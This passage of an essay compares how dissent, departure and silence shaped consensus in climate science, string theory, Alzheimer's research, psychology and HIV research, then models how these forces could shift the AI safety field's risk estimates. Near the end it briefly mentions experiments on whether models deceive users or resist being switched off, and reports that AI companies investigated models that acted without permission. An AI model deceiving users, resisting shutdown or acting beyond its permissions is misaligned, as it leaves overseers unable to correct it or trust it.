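The IPCC uses "more likely than not" for a probability above 50 per cent and "low confidence" for weak or conflicting evidence. Both could apply to the same claim, so the 2013 rating was not a reversal. The IPCC also warned against comparing its reports directly, because it had both reviewed new evidence and changed its guidance on uncertainty.

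Landsea was therefore partly right. The historical record was too poor to show a human influence in 2005, and the IPCC still has low confidence in long-term trends in the number of storms. But he expected any effect to be small, and the later evidence on major storms gives more cause for concern than his letter did. He stayed in the field and rose to head a forecasting branch at the National Hurricane Center. He and Knutson still argue in *Can we detect a change in Atlantic hurricanes today due to human-caused climate change?* that nobody can confidently detect a greenhouse trend in Atlantic hurricanes, though they accept that some human influence may be present but too small to detect. Since IPCC authors assess published research, papers by Landsea and other sceptics probably influenced the 2013 rating more than his resignation did.

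Richard Tol, an economist at the University of Sussex, gave up even less when he stepped down in September 2013 from the team drafting a summary for policymakers. He had joined it automatically because he led a chapter of the 2014 report on the effects of climate change, he explained in an essay partly reprinted in Curry (2014), *Stavins and Tol on IPCC WG3*. The press noticed his departure only the following spring. He told a reporter that "the drafts became too alarmist", but acknowledged that some other authors strongly disagreed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why one economist pulled out of new UN climate change report*.

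Tol's complaint was mostly about emphasis. In National Review's *IPCC Insider Rejects Global-Warming Report* (2014), he called much of the science sound and supported the IPCC's purpose, but argued that many of the more worrying effects of climate change are symptoms of poverty and bad management. He kept his role on his chapter, and the IPCC (2014) pointed out that he had taken an active part in the meeting that approved the summary. His withdrawal does not seem to have softened the summary much, since the final draft still warned of disrupted food supplies, slower economic growth and possibly irreversible damage to coral reefs.

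Critics then found mistakes in Tol's own work. Ward, a persistent critic of Tol, began asking him in October 2013 to correct several papers, and some corrections followed. An LSE document alleges that a 2009 paper, in which Tol collected estimates of warming's economic effects, misreported at least four of 14 data points. These mistakes weaken his authority on how harmful warming will be, but they do not settle whether the summary's tone was alarmist, which is partly a matter of judgement.

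Judith Curry made the most complete break of the three. In 2005 she had been on the other side of the hurricane dispute from Landsea. She co-wrote a study that found a substantial rise in the strongest storms since 1970, and Trenberth cited it against him. She later came to believe that climate scientists were understating their uncertainty, and on 1 January 2017 she gave up a tenured post at Georgia Tech. In *Statement to the Committee on Science, Space and Technology*, Curry (2017) told Congress that an organised effort to defend a consensus on human-caused warming was stifling disagreement.

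In the post announcing her departure, Curry (2017) complained that universities, journals and funders rewarded only research that went in approved directions. She no longer knew what to tell young scientists, who she said often faced a choice of "scientific integrity versus career suicide". She considered trying to change the system from inside but did not want to fight that battle. Her more ordinary reasons were that she was a few years short of 65, no longer needed the salary and had grown bored with academic publishing. She also had other work to go to at a weather forecasting company she had founded with a colleague in 2006, which by then employed seven other scientists with doctorates.

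The IPCC has since moved away from Curry's position. In 2013 it called it extremely likely that humans were the main cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century, and in 2021 it called human influence on the warming unequivocal. She may still have been right that young sceptics had reason to fear for their careers, because a field can treat its critics badly and still be correct. If she was right, her departure left them worse off, because she had been advising several of them and they lost a tenured ally.

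### String theory

Climate scientists collect new evidence every year, but theoretical physicists have had no comparable evidence to help settle their dispute over string theory. The theory treats particles as tiny vibrating strings and offers a way to combine gravity with quantum mechanics. In 2006 Lee Smolin, in *The Trouble with Physics*, and Peter Woit, in *Not Even Wrong*, argued that it had dominated its field for two decades without making an experimentally testable prediction. It seemed to allow an enormous number of possible universes, perhaps 10<sup>500</sup>, so its supporters could fit it to almost any result.

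Smolin thought the job market kept string theory dominant. He wrote that in the previous fifteen years American research universities had hired only three assistant professors who worked on other approaches to quantum gravity, and that all three had joined the same group. A young physicist who doubted string theory could work on it anyway or risk having no career. He wanted universities and funders to support rival approaches deliberately.

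Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, reviewed both books in "All Strung Out?" (2007). He replied that physicists had chosen string theory because it had produced better ideas, and that Smolin and Woit were blaming sociology for the results of scientific judgement. Smolin's figure fits either explanation, because universities would hire few people from a rival school if they were prejudiced against it or if it had made little progress.

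The dispute over string theory is still open, and no experiment has confirmed either the theory or its rivals. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, has not found the additional particles that many string theorists hoped for, but the theory allows those particles to be too heavy for the collider to produce. String theorists can point to useful mathematics and a better understanding of black holes.

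Smolin and Woit could argue against string theory because neither needed string theorists to hire him. Smolin worked at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, which a founder of the company behind the BlackBerry had paid to set up, and Woit taught in a mathematics department. A graduate student who agreed with them might have had to leave physics, and few people would have heard why.

### Alzheimer's disease

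Critics of Alzheimer's research made a similar complaint, but expensive trials have since tested part of it. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, the disease begins when a protein fragment called beta-amyloid builds up in the brain. Drug companies spent years trying to remove it, and trial after trial failed.

In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley published an investigation in STAT, a medical news outlet, about what she called an Alzheimer's "cabal". More than two dozen scientists told her that supporters of the amyloid hypothesis had used their influence over grants, journals, conferences and tenure to suppress other ideas, such as infection as a cause. Begley had sought out people who felt excluded, so their number does not show how common the problem was. But they independently described the same obstacles, and some gave names and details.

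Three years later an antibody finally worked, though not very well. In *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, van Dyck and colleagues (2023) reported a trial of 1,795 people who received either lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of impairment, patients on the placebo got worse by 1.66 points and those on lecanemab by 1.21. The drug slowed the decline by 27 per cent, but many doctors doubt that a patient or her family would notice a difference of 0.45 points. About one in eight patients on the drug also had swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms. A second antibody, donanemab, had a broadly similar benefit in a trial of 1,736 people.

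Dissenters who considered amyloid irrelevant to Alzheimer's were probably wrong, since removing it slowed the disease. Those who thought it was only part of the cause can point out that much of the decline continued despite treatment. The trials cannot show whether rival approaches would have produced a better treatment by now if they had received more funding. The field may have underfunded those approaches even though the idea it favored was partly correct.

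The dissenters could not run the decisive trial themselves because it needed well over a thousand patients and a large drug company to fund it. Companies had little reason to fund such a large trial of an idea with few supporters.

### Psychology after 2011

Psychologists could test each other's claims much more cheaply. In 2011 Daryl Bem, a respected social psychologist, published nine experiments in a leading journal that seemed to show that people can sense future events. Three other psychologists repeated one of the experiments and found no effect. The journal had a policy of not publishing replications and would not consider their paper, so they took it to PLOS ONE, an online journal that accepts sound research whether or not it is exciting.

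Many psychologists realised that if standard methods could support Bem's conclusion, they could support almost anything. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn demonstrated this in "False-Positive Psychology" (2011) by producing a statistically significant result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger. They got this absurd result by measuring many things, reporting only some of them and checking the data before deciding when to stop collecting it. They calculated that combining four such habits would produce a false effect about 61 per cent of the time, compared with the accepted rate of 5 per cent.

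Brian Nosek, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, organised about 270 colleagues to repeat 100 published studies. In 2015 they reported that 97 per cent of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36 per cent of the replications did. The reformers also changed how psychologists publish. In 2013 the journal Cortex began to accept some papers based on their planned methods, before anyone knew the results, and hundreds of journals have since adopted the format.

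Reformers in psychology met resistance. Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues argued in 2016 that many replications had differed too much from the originals to count against them. Susan Fiske, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science, complained in a draft article of "methodological terrorism" by critics on social media. But the reformers did not have to persuade their opponents, because they could publish elsewhere and any doubter with a few hundred participants could repeat a disputed experiment.

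Nosek had tenure when he started, and so did many of his allies. A private foundation gave his new Center for Open Science more than $5 million in 2013, so the reformers did not depend on the senior psychologists whose findings they were testing. Junior researchers could join a project with hundreds of authors, which exposed them less than attacking a famous professor alone. All this made voice less risky, but the reformers also had a good case, and they would have achieved much less if most of the 100 effects had replicated.

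### A dissenter who was wrong about HIV

Peter Duesberg had most of the same protections. He was a professor at Berkeley and a member of the National Academy of Sciences, with a strong reputation in cancer research, when he argued in 1987 that HIV does not cause AIDS. He blamed drug use and, later, anti-HIV medicines. He lost a major federal grant but kept his professorship and continued to argue his position for decades.

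New treatments that suppress HIV sharply reduced AIDS deaths from 1996, which should have settled whether HIV causes AIDS. Yet in 2000 President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa invited Duesberg and other doubters onto an advisory panel, and Mbeki's government delayed the use of antiretroviral drugs. *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere et al., 2008) put the number of deaths caused by the delay at more than 330,000. Duesberg was only one influence on Mbeki, but Duesberg's credentials made it easier to present a settled question as open.

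Specialists had answered Duesberg in detail for years. He failed because the evidence was against him, and the research community would have gained nothing by working harder to keep him.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

Curry and Duesberg had entered the fields they criticised, but other potential dissenters may stay out of a field because of who is already there. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for signs of this by studying what happens after an eminent scientist dies. The title comes from a remark by the physicist Max Planck, who thought that a new truth becomes accepted because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it.

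They started with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States and found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of the 452 had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, an algorithm found other articles on the same narrow subject. They counted each set of articles as a subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields.

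For comparison, they used 31,142 subfields of stars who had not died, matched by the journal and year of the star's paper, its number of authors and citations, and the star's age. For example, one match for a 1998 yeast study in *Science* by Ira Herskowitz, who had died, was a hepatitis C study that Alan Perelson published in the same journal that year. The two groups of subfields had followed similar paths before the deaths, so a gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the loss of the star.

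After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published much less in the subfield, while other scientists published more. The increase averaged 8.6 per cent in the 2015 version of Azoulay and colleagues' paper. It was measured against a comparison group because research in an ageing subfield tends to decline anyway.

The subfields gained overall because co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the articles. Roughly, if a subfield would otherwise have produced 100 articles, 89 would have come from others. An 8.6 per cent increase in those adds about eight articles, more than the five or six lost if the co-authors' output fell by half.

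Most of the newcomers had worked in other subfields. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues were surprised that the star's existing competitors did not take over.

Few of the stars sat on federal grant review panels or held important editorial posts just before they died, so they had apparently not used such positions to keep outsiders away. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the prospect of challenging such an eminent person was enough to discourage newcomers. Outsiders mostly entered subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Even there, fewer arrived if the remaining researchers were a close-knit group, relied on a narrow set of ideas, or included allies of the star who controlled funding or journals.

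Hirschman's scheme doesn't cover people who never join. If eminent AI safety researchers discourage outsiders in the same way, some of the missing dissenters will be economists or machine learning researchers who looked at the field and chose another subject. Surveys of members or leavers would miss them. A famous researcher could have this effect without criticising anyone, and might not understand why so few sceptics apply to work nearby.

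The comparison has limits. Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their results to sciences organised differently from biomedicine. Citations show that other scientists used the new work, not that the star scientist who died had been wrong. Earlier studies also cast doubt on Planck's remark, finding little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas.

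### How AI risk differs

The psychologists had time to finish their argument. Nosek's replication project took more than three years, and few participants had a much better-paid job waiting elsewhere, as many AI safety researchers do. In the earlier example, Maria's offer from Anthropic made it easier for her to argue only if she could make her case in about six months. A reform that takes years needs people who will turn down such offers or who have a secure post like Nosek's. Good outside options could still help if they were independent of the field's leaders and let a dissenter continue the argument, as the Perimeter Institute did for Smolin.

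The AI safety field is also young and small. Psychology had thousands of laboratories and many tenured professors, so Nosek could find 270 collaborators even though much of the profession was indifferent or hostile. A dissenter in AI safety has far fewer potential allies, many of whom know each other and many of whom depend on the same funder. The researchers who shaped the prevailing estimates are mostly still mid-career, so waiting for a new generation would take decades. Many people in the field expect AI to become dangerous much sooner.

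A young field has some advantages for dissenters, though. Fewer people have spent their careers on the prevailing view, and a newcomer can read the main arguments in months. She can also post a reply on a forum the day she writes it, whereas the psychologists who failed to replicate Bem's experiment had to find another journal.

The greatest difficulty for a researcher who disputes AI risk estimates is that she cannot test the central forecast, human extinction, with repeated observations. Psychologists could rerun an experiment, doctors could compare 1,795 patients, and hurricane researchers get a new season every year. Nobody can run such tests on human extinction, so in this respect AI risk most resembles string theory, where two decades of argument have not settled the dispute.

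Some of the claims behind a risk estimate are easier to test. Researchers can repeat an experiment on whether a current model deceives its users or resists being switched off, often for less than a psychology study costs. A dissenter who shows that a famous result of this kind does not replicate should get a hearing, whatever her rank. But her colleagues can accept the new result and keep their estimate, as Steven Byrnes granted some of Belrose and Pope's points without accepting their low estimate.

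## What do departure, argument and silence do to the field's collective belief?

People who report that the AI safety field puts the risk from AI at about a quarter are summarising the individual estimates they could collect, because the field has no belief of its own. Which estimates they can collect depends on who has stayed in the field and who is willing to answer.

In an invented example, a hundred researchers estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Thirty put it at 5 per cent, fifty at 20 per cent and twenty at 60 per cent, so the mean is 23.5 per cent.

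| What happens | Estimates an outsider can see | Mean of those estimates | Mean belief of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone speaks and nobody is persuaded | 100 | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Half the lowest group leaves | 85 | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| Everyone stays, but 20 of the lowest group keep silent | 80 | 28.1% | 23.5% |
| Everyone speaks, and the middle group moves to 17% | 100 | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Half the highest group leaves | 90 | 19.4% | 23.5% |

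In three of these cases, the visible mean moves although nobody has changed their mind. Only argument changes what the researchers believe, and it moves the mean least. The three-point shift is hypothetical, but it is close to the five-point drop in the worried side's median in the adversarial collaboration.

The ten people who leave the highest group move the mean further than the fifteen who leave the lowest, because 60 per cent is much further from the mean than 5 per cent. The median is 20 per cent in every case except the one where the middle group changes its mind, and it would still be 20 if all thirty of the lowest group left. Departures at either end therefore have little effect on a survey that reports the median, but its readers will not learn that anyone left.

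The mean is also a poor guide to which arguments people hear. Suppose a newcomer asks five randomly chosen colleagues for their estimates. If everyone is present and willing to answer, there is a 16 per cent chance that none of the five belongs to the lowest group. If half that group has left, the chance is 37 per cent. If instead nobody has left but twenty of the group keep silent, it is 50 per cent among those who will answer. A newcomer who hears no low estimates could easily conclude that nobody who has thought about AI risk considers it small.

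### Why exit and silence need different remedies

If fifteen members of the lowest group had kept quiet instead of leaving, an outsider would have seen the same 85 estimates, with the same mean of 26.8 per cent. But a remedy for departure may have no effect on silence, and vice versa.

A funder who notices that low estimates are scarce might pay for more sceptics to join the field. This could help if earlier sceptics left for better jobs. If they are still there but afraid to speak, the new sceptics will probably learn to keep quiet too. An anonymous survey would bring the mean back to 23.5 per cent if the dissenters had stayed and kept quiet, but leave it at 26.8 per cent if they had left. Comparing anonymous answers with signed ones can therefore show whether dissenters are keeping quiet, but someone has to track down those who left to learn what they think.

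Silence can also change real beliefs, because researchers defer to one another. Suppose each member of the middle group updates her estimate by giving a quarter of the weight to the mean she hears and the rest to her own view. If everyone speaks, the mean is 23.5 per cent and her estimate rises from 20 to about 21. If twenty sceptics are silent, she hears a mean of 28.1 per cent and her estimate rises to 22. The difference is small, but she sincerely believes the higher figure, and an anonymous survey would record it as her opinion.

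### When hidden disagreement comes out

The economist Timur Kuran called this kind of silence preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definitions. A private preference is what someone would express without social pressure, and a public preference is what she conveys to others. She falsifies her preference when she chooses a public one that differs from her private one. Kuran's terms are about preferences, but they apply just as well to a researcher who puts the risk at 5 per cent and lets her colleagues assume she puts it at 20.

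In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran argued that major revolutions surprise people because those who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak. The government then seems unshakeable, but a minor event can make the opposition look slightly larger, which persuades more people to join it, and so on until the government's support collapses. In *Now out of Never*, he applied the idea to the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989. By hiding their opposition, East Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising.

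The researchers in the example could behave the same way. Ten members of the lowest group speak openly and twenty are silent. Each silent researcher will speak once enough others have. The two boldest need to hear eleven people, and each of the others needs to hear one more than the last, up to the most timid, who needs twenty-nine. Since only ten are speaking, none of the twenty speaks. Then one of the two boldest receives a good job offer and decides that ten is enough. She becomes the eleventh speaker, which prompts the other bold researcher to speak, then the next, until all thirty have spoken. The visible mean falls from 28.1 to 23.5 per cent in a few weeks.

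The outcome depends on details that nobody could have observed. If the second researcher had needed to hear twelve people instead of eleven, the process would have stopped with the first, but the group would have looked the same before the job offer. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used computer simulations to test Kuran's theory and examine what makes such collapses more or less likely. It treats them as possible but rare.

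An informational cascade can also break suddenly, but that takes new evidence. Kuran's silent opponents already have all the evidence they need and are waiting for others to speak out.

Nobody has shown that a large number of AI safety researchers are waiting in this way. Kuran's theory is hard to test in advance, because a real consensus and a false one look the same until something exposes the false one. It is also too easy to apply afterwards. Kuran himself noted that an unexpected revolution will seem inevitable in hindsight, because it exposes conflicts that people had hidden. A critic who is sure that the field privately doubts its own estimates can treat every public endorsement as another falsified preference.

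The closest thing to such an episode in AI safety went in the opposite direction. After Jacob Coxon resigned, senior colleagues at Anthropic came forward with alarming estimates. This fits Kuran's pattern, in which one person speaking out makes it easier for the next. But one of them, Evan Hubinger, might have given the same figure to anyone who asked him in August, in which case Coxon's resignation only drew attention to his view. Any hidden disagreement in the AI companies may well come from people who think the risk is higher than they have admitted.

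Sudden candour would also change less than a revolution does. In the example, the sceptics' silence raises the mean by 4.6 percentage points. Once they have all spoken, the mean can fall further only if they persuade someone. The prevailing estimate would collapse only if many people in the middle group were also overstating their beliefs.

### Which members can a group not lose?

Hirschman's sixth chapter gives another reason why a group's position may differ from the average of its members' views. He started from a standard argument about two political parties competing on a left-right spectrum. Each party can win voters by moving towards the centre without losing those at its own far end, who would like the other party even less, so both should end up close together in the middle.

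Hirschman objected that these captive voters can write angry letters, work for a candidate they like and make their leaders' lives unpleasant. A party that responds only to lost votes will move to the centre, but one that also responds to complaints will stop short of it or even move away from it. A party interested only in votes would hardly have nominated Barry Goldwater, as the Republicans did in 1964. He was far to the right of most voters and lost heavily.

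A group that pays more attention to voice than to exit should therefore drift towards the views of its captive members, those with nowhere else to go. If the twenty researchers who believe 60 per cent are captive and argue twice as much as everyone else, a listener who gives every argument equal weight will arrive at an average of 29.6 per cent. If instead the thirty who believe 5 per cent are captive and argue twice as much, the average will be 19.2 per cent.

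AI safety organisations probably respond more to voice than to exit, since a departure doesn't reduce their income and gives them little information. It is less obvious who the captive members are.

Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason to stay in the field, because no other field works on the problem that matters most to her. A colleague who thinks the risk is tiny can leave without feeling that she has abandoned humanity. On this account, the field's risk estimates should drift upwards.

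Members who depend on the field for their income are also captive, though in a different sense. Sceptics among them, like Joan, add nothing to the drift if they are too worried about their jobs to argue. Hirschman's prediction requires captives who are free to be a nuisance, such as the leaders of MIRI.

Departures may affect belief differently inside an AI company. Its most worried researchers can leave for a non-profit, where they can still work on the problem and also criticise the company. If they go, the people who remain will be less worried on average, so the company's estimate could fall while the field's rises. Samuel Marks's remark that senior Anthropic staff are the most concerned counts against this, at least for Anthropic. Worried people there may believe that they have more influence if they stay.

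*Taking Voice Seriously* supports Hirschman on members who cannot leave but disagrees with him about those who have some chance to leave. It argues that people with few chances to leave are more likely to act together and can tell leaders where they have gone too far. If so, leaders will respond to members who can leave easily and to those who cannot leave at all, but neglect those in between. In AI safety, the neglected group might be policy researchers, who are easier to keep than engineers but less committed to a fight than people with no alternative.

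Yudkowsky has argued longer and more forcefully than almost anyone for a risk estimate above 95 per cent, yet the median estimate at the 2026 summit was 25 per cent. He may have raised the median, but he did not persuade most of his listeners to come anywhere near his estimate.

### What leavers can build

Departure does less harm to a field's collective belief if the leavers keep working on the same question. If the fifteen who leave the lowest group start their own institute, the mean estimate rises to 26.8 per cent among their old colleagues and is 5 per cent at the institute. The mean of all hundred is still 23.5 per cent, so an outsider who consults both organisations loses no information. Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes both left OpenAI and founded research organisations, so this is realistic for people with good reputations and willing donors.

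A separate institute can also protect an unpopular idea from being abandoned too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman explored this possibility in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. He starts with four medical researchers who must choose between an old treatment they understand well and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two try the new one.

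Suppose that the new treatment is better, but both researchers get slightly discouraging results, which have a 40 per cent chance of occurring if it is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse. All four share their results and revise their estimates, which fall to 18, 30, 32 and 46 per cent. Nobody now thinks that the new treatment is the better bet, so nobody tries it again. They learn nothing about it from more work with the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance that both researchers get such results is 16 per cent.

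If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 56 per cent. She would have run another experiment, which might have shown that the new treatment works.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, every researcher saw everyone's results, and in others, each saw only those of two neighbours in a ring. The ring groups were more likely to settle on the better treatment, but they took much longer. Results spread slowly around the ring, so bad luck in one part did not discourage everyone at once, but good results also took longer to reach everyone. Zollman found a similar trade-off between speed and reliability when he examined every possible network of up to six people.

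Sceptics who move to their own institute are a little like researchers on the far side of the ring. They hear less about each discouraging result and are under less pressure to give up. If they turn out to be right, their old colleagues can still learn from them.

### Do Zollman's results apply to AI risk?

Zollman named three assumptions in his model that readers might question: that researchers learn from the success of whatever they try, that the old treatment's success rate is already known and reveals nothing about the new one, and that the new treatment can have only a few possible success rates, all known in advance. He thought the first was harmless and the other two less so, but he reported that another model without them led to similar conclusions.

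The second assumption fits AI risk badly. If everybody in the field became convinced the risk was high, companies would still release new models and everyone could see how they behaved. Zollman pointed out that the trap depends on researchers having to pursue a theory to get evidence about it. Passive observers would keep receiving evidence whatever they believed. His model is more relevant to specific lines of research, such as experiments on whether ordinary training reliably gives an AI the goals its developers intended. If only sceptics consider such work promising and they all give up, the field may never see the results.

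*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations under a wider range of conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the new treatment succeeded 50.1 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent, which is an extremely small difference to detect. With ten researchers each running a thousand trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

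Larger groups also gained little from communicating less. With a hundred researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the right answer but took an average of 1,977 rounds, while the fully connected group found it 99.12 per cent of the time and took an average of 20. Rosenstock and her co-authors concluded that less communication helps only with problems made hard by few researchers, small batches of data or theories that are difficult to tell apart.

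A defender of exit could correctly reply that estimating the chance of human extinction is about as hard as a problem can be. Rosenstock and colleagues mention two experiments with human subjects that offer some evidence of a similar effect, but they doubt that anyone can say which real communities resemble which model. They also cite simulations in which better-connected groups did better when some participants only wanted to sway the others towards their own view. These simulations may be more realistic for a field in which many researchers work for companies with something to sell.

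Rosenstock and colleagues also suggest a better remedy than cutting communication. Stubborn researchers, who keep testing a theory after it stops looking promising, can prevent a group from giving it up too soon while everyone continues to share results. A sceptic who stays and keeps running her own experiments could therefore provide the main benefit Zollman found in separation, as long as her employer tolerates this.

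*How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that whatever keeps a variety of theories alive, including stubbornness, can also delay agreement on a good one. The diversity should last until researchers have tested the alternatives and then end, but people who have founded an institute around a low estimate of AI risk may find the institute hard to close.

The best-known historical example supporting Zollman's idea has also become much less convincing. Most stomach ulcers come from a bacterium, but for decades doctors blamed acid. According to the usual account, they abandoned the bacterial theory because of a single study in 1954, in which the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. He had used a stain that does not show this bacterium well. His result spread widely, and nobody returned to the theory until Robin Warren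 and Barry Marshall proved it right in the 1980s.

In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the English-language medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that hardly anyone was still pursuing the bacterial theory. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, others had failed to replicate their results, and surgery to reduce stomach acid seemed to work. Doctors had already abandoned the theory, so Palmer's study could not have been the cause.

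Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a replacement. When evidence goes against a good theory, scientists usually split into camps instead of abandoning it together. Also, the more people read a mistake, the more there are who might notice it. This favours voice, because a sceptic who publishes where her opponents will read her gives them a chance to find her errors as well as their own.

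### How much of the actual estimates could this explain?

At realistic rates, departures probably change the field's average very little. Benjamin Todd estimated that 20 per cent of the most engaged effective altruists drop out over five years. Suppose the hundred researchers leave at about that rate, and those in the lowest group are twice as likely to leave as the others. Then 30 per cent of the lowest group and 15 per cent of the rest leave, and the average rises from 23.5 to 24.5 per cent. Even if the whole lowest group left and everyone else stayed, the average would rise only to 31.4 per cent.

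The gap between AI safety leaders and machine learning researchers is larger than that. The mean answer at the 2026 summit was 34 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent in the AI Impacts survey. Bringing the summit's mean down to 18.3 would take another 57 people who answered 2 per cent, almost as many as the 59 who responded. That many people are unlikely to have left a small group of leaders over their risk estimates. It seems more likely that most of them never joined, since people who think the danger is small have little reason to make a career of preventing it. The two surveys also asked different questions.

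Silence could matter more than exit, since far more people can keep quiet in a year than can change careers. But the number who keep quiet is unknown, and they may hold high estimates as well as low ones. If ten people in the lowest group and ten in the highest kept silent, the mean of the visible estimates would be 21.3 per cent, slightly below the true mean.

New recruits can easily outweigh both. The field's funding is growing quickly, so suppose that fifty new researchers arrive after fifteen sceptics leave. If the recruits resemble the AI Impacts sample, with a mean of 18.3 per cent, they bring the field's mean back to 23.6 per cent, almost cancelling the effect of the departures. If they join because they are already alarmed and resemble the people at the summit, the mean rises to 29.4 per cent. An organisation that wants to know why its average estimate has changed should therefore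 examine its recent hires before its departures.

Events also change beliefs directly. AI systems improved rapidly in 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had to investigate models that had acted without permission. If such news led all hundred researchers to raise their estimates by a third, the mean would reach 31.3 per cent, about as high as if every member of the lowest group had resigned. But someone who expected disaster at this level of ability may be reassured that none has happened, and the founders of Mechanize saw the improvement of AI models through trial and error as a reason for optimism. If the summit's organisers repeat their survey and find a higher mean, the most likely explanation will be that people changed their minds or that different people came, and sceptics leaving will explain only a small part of the increase.
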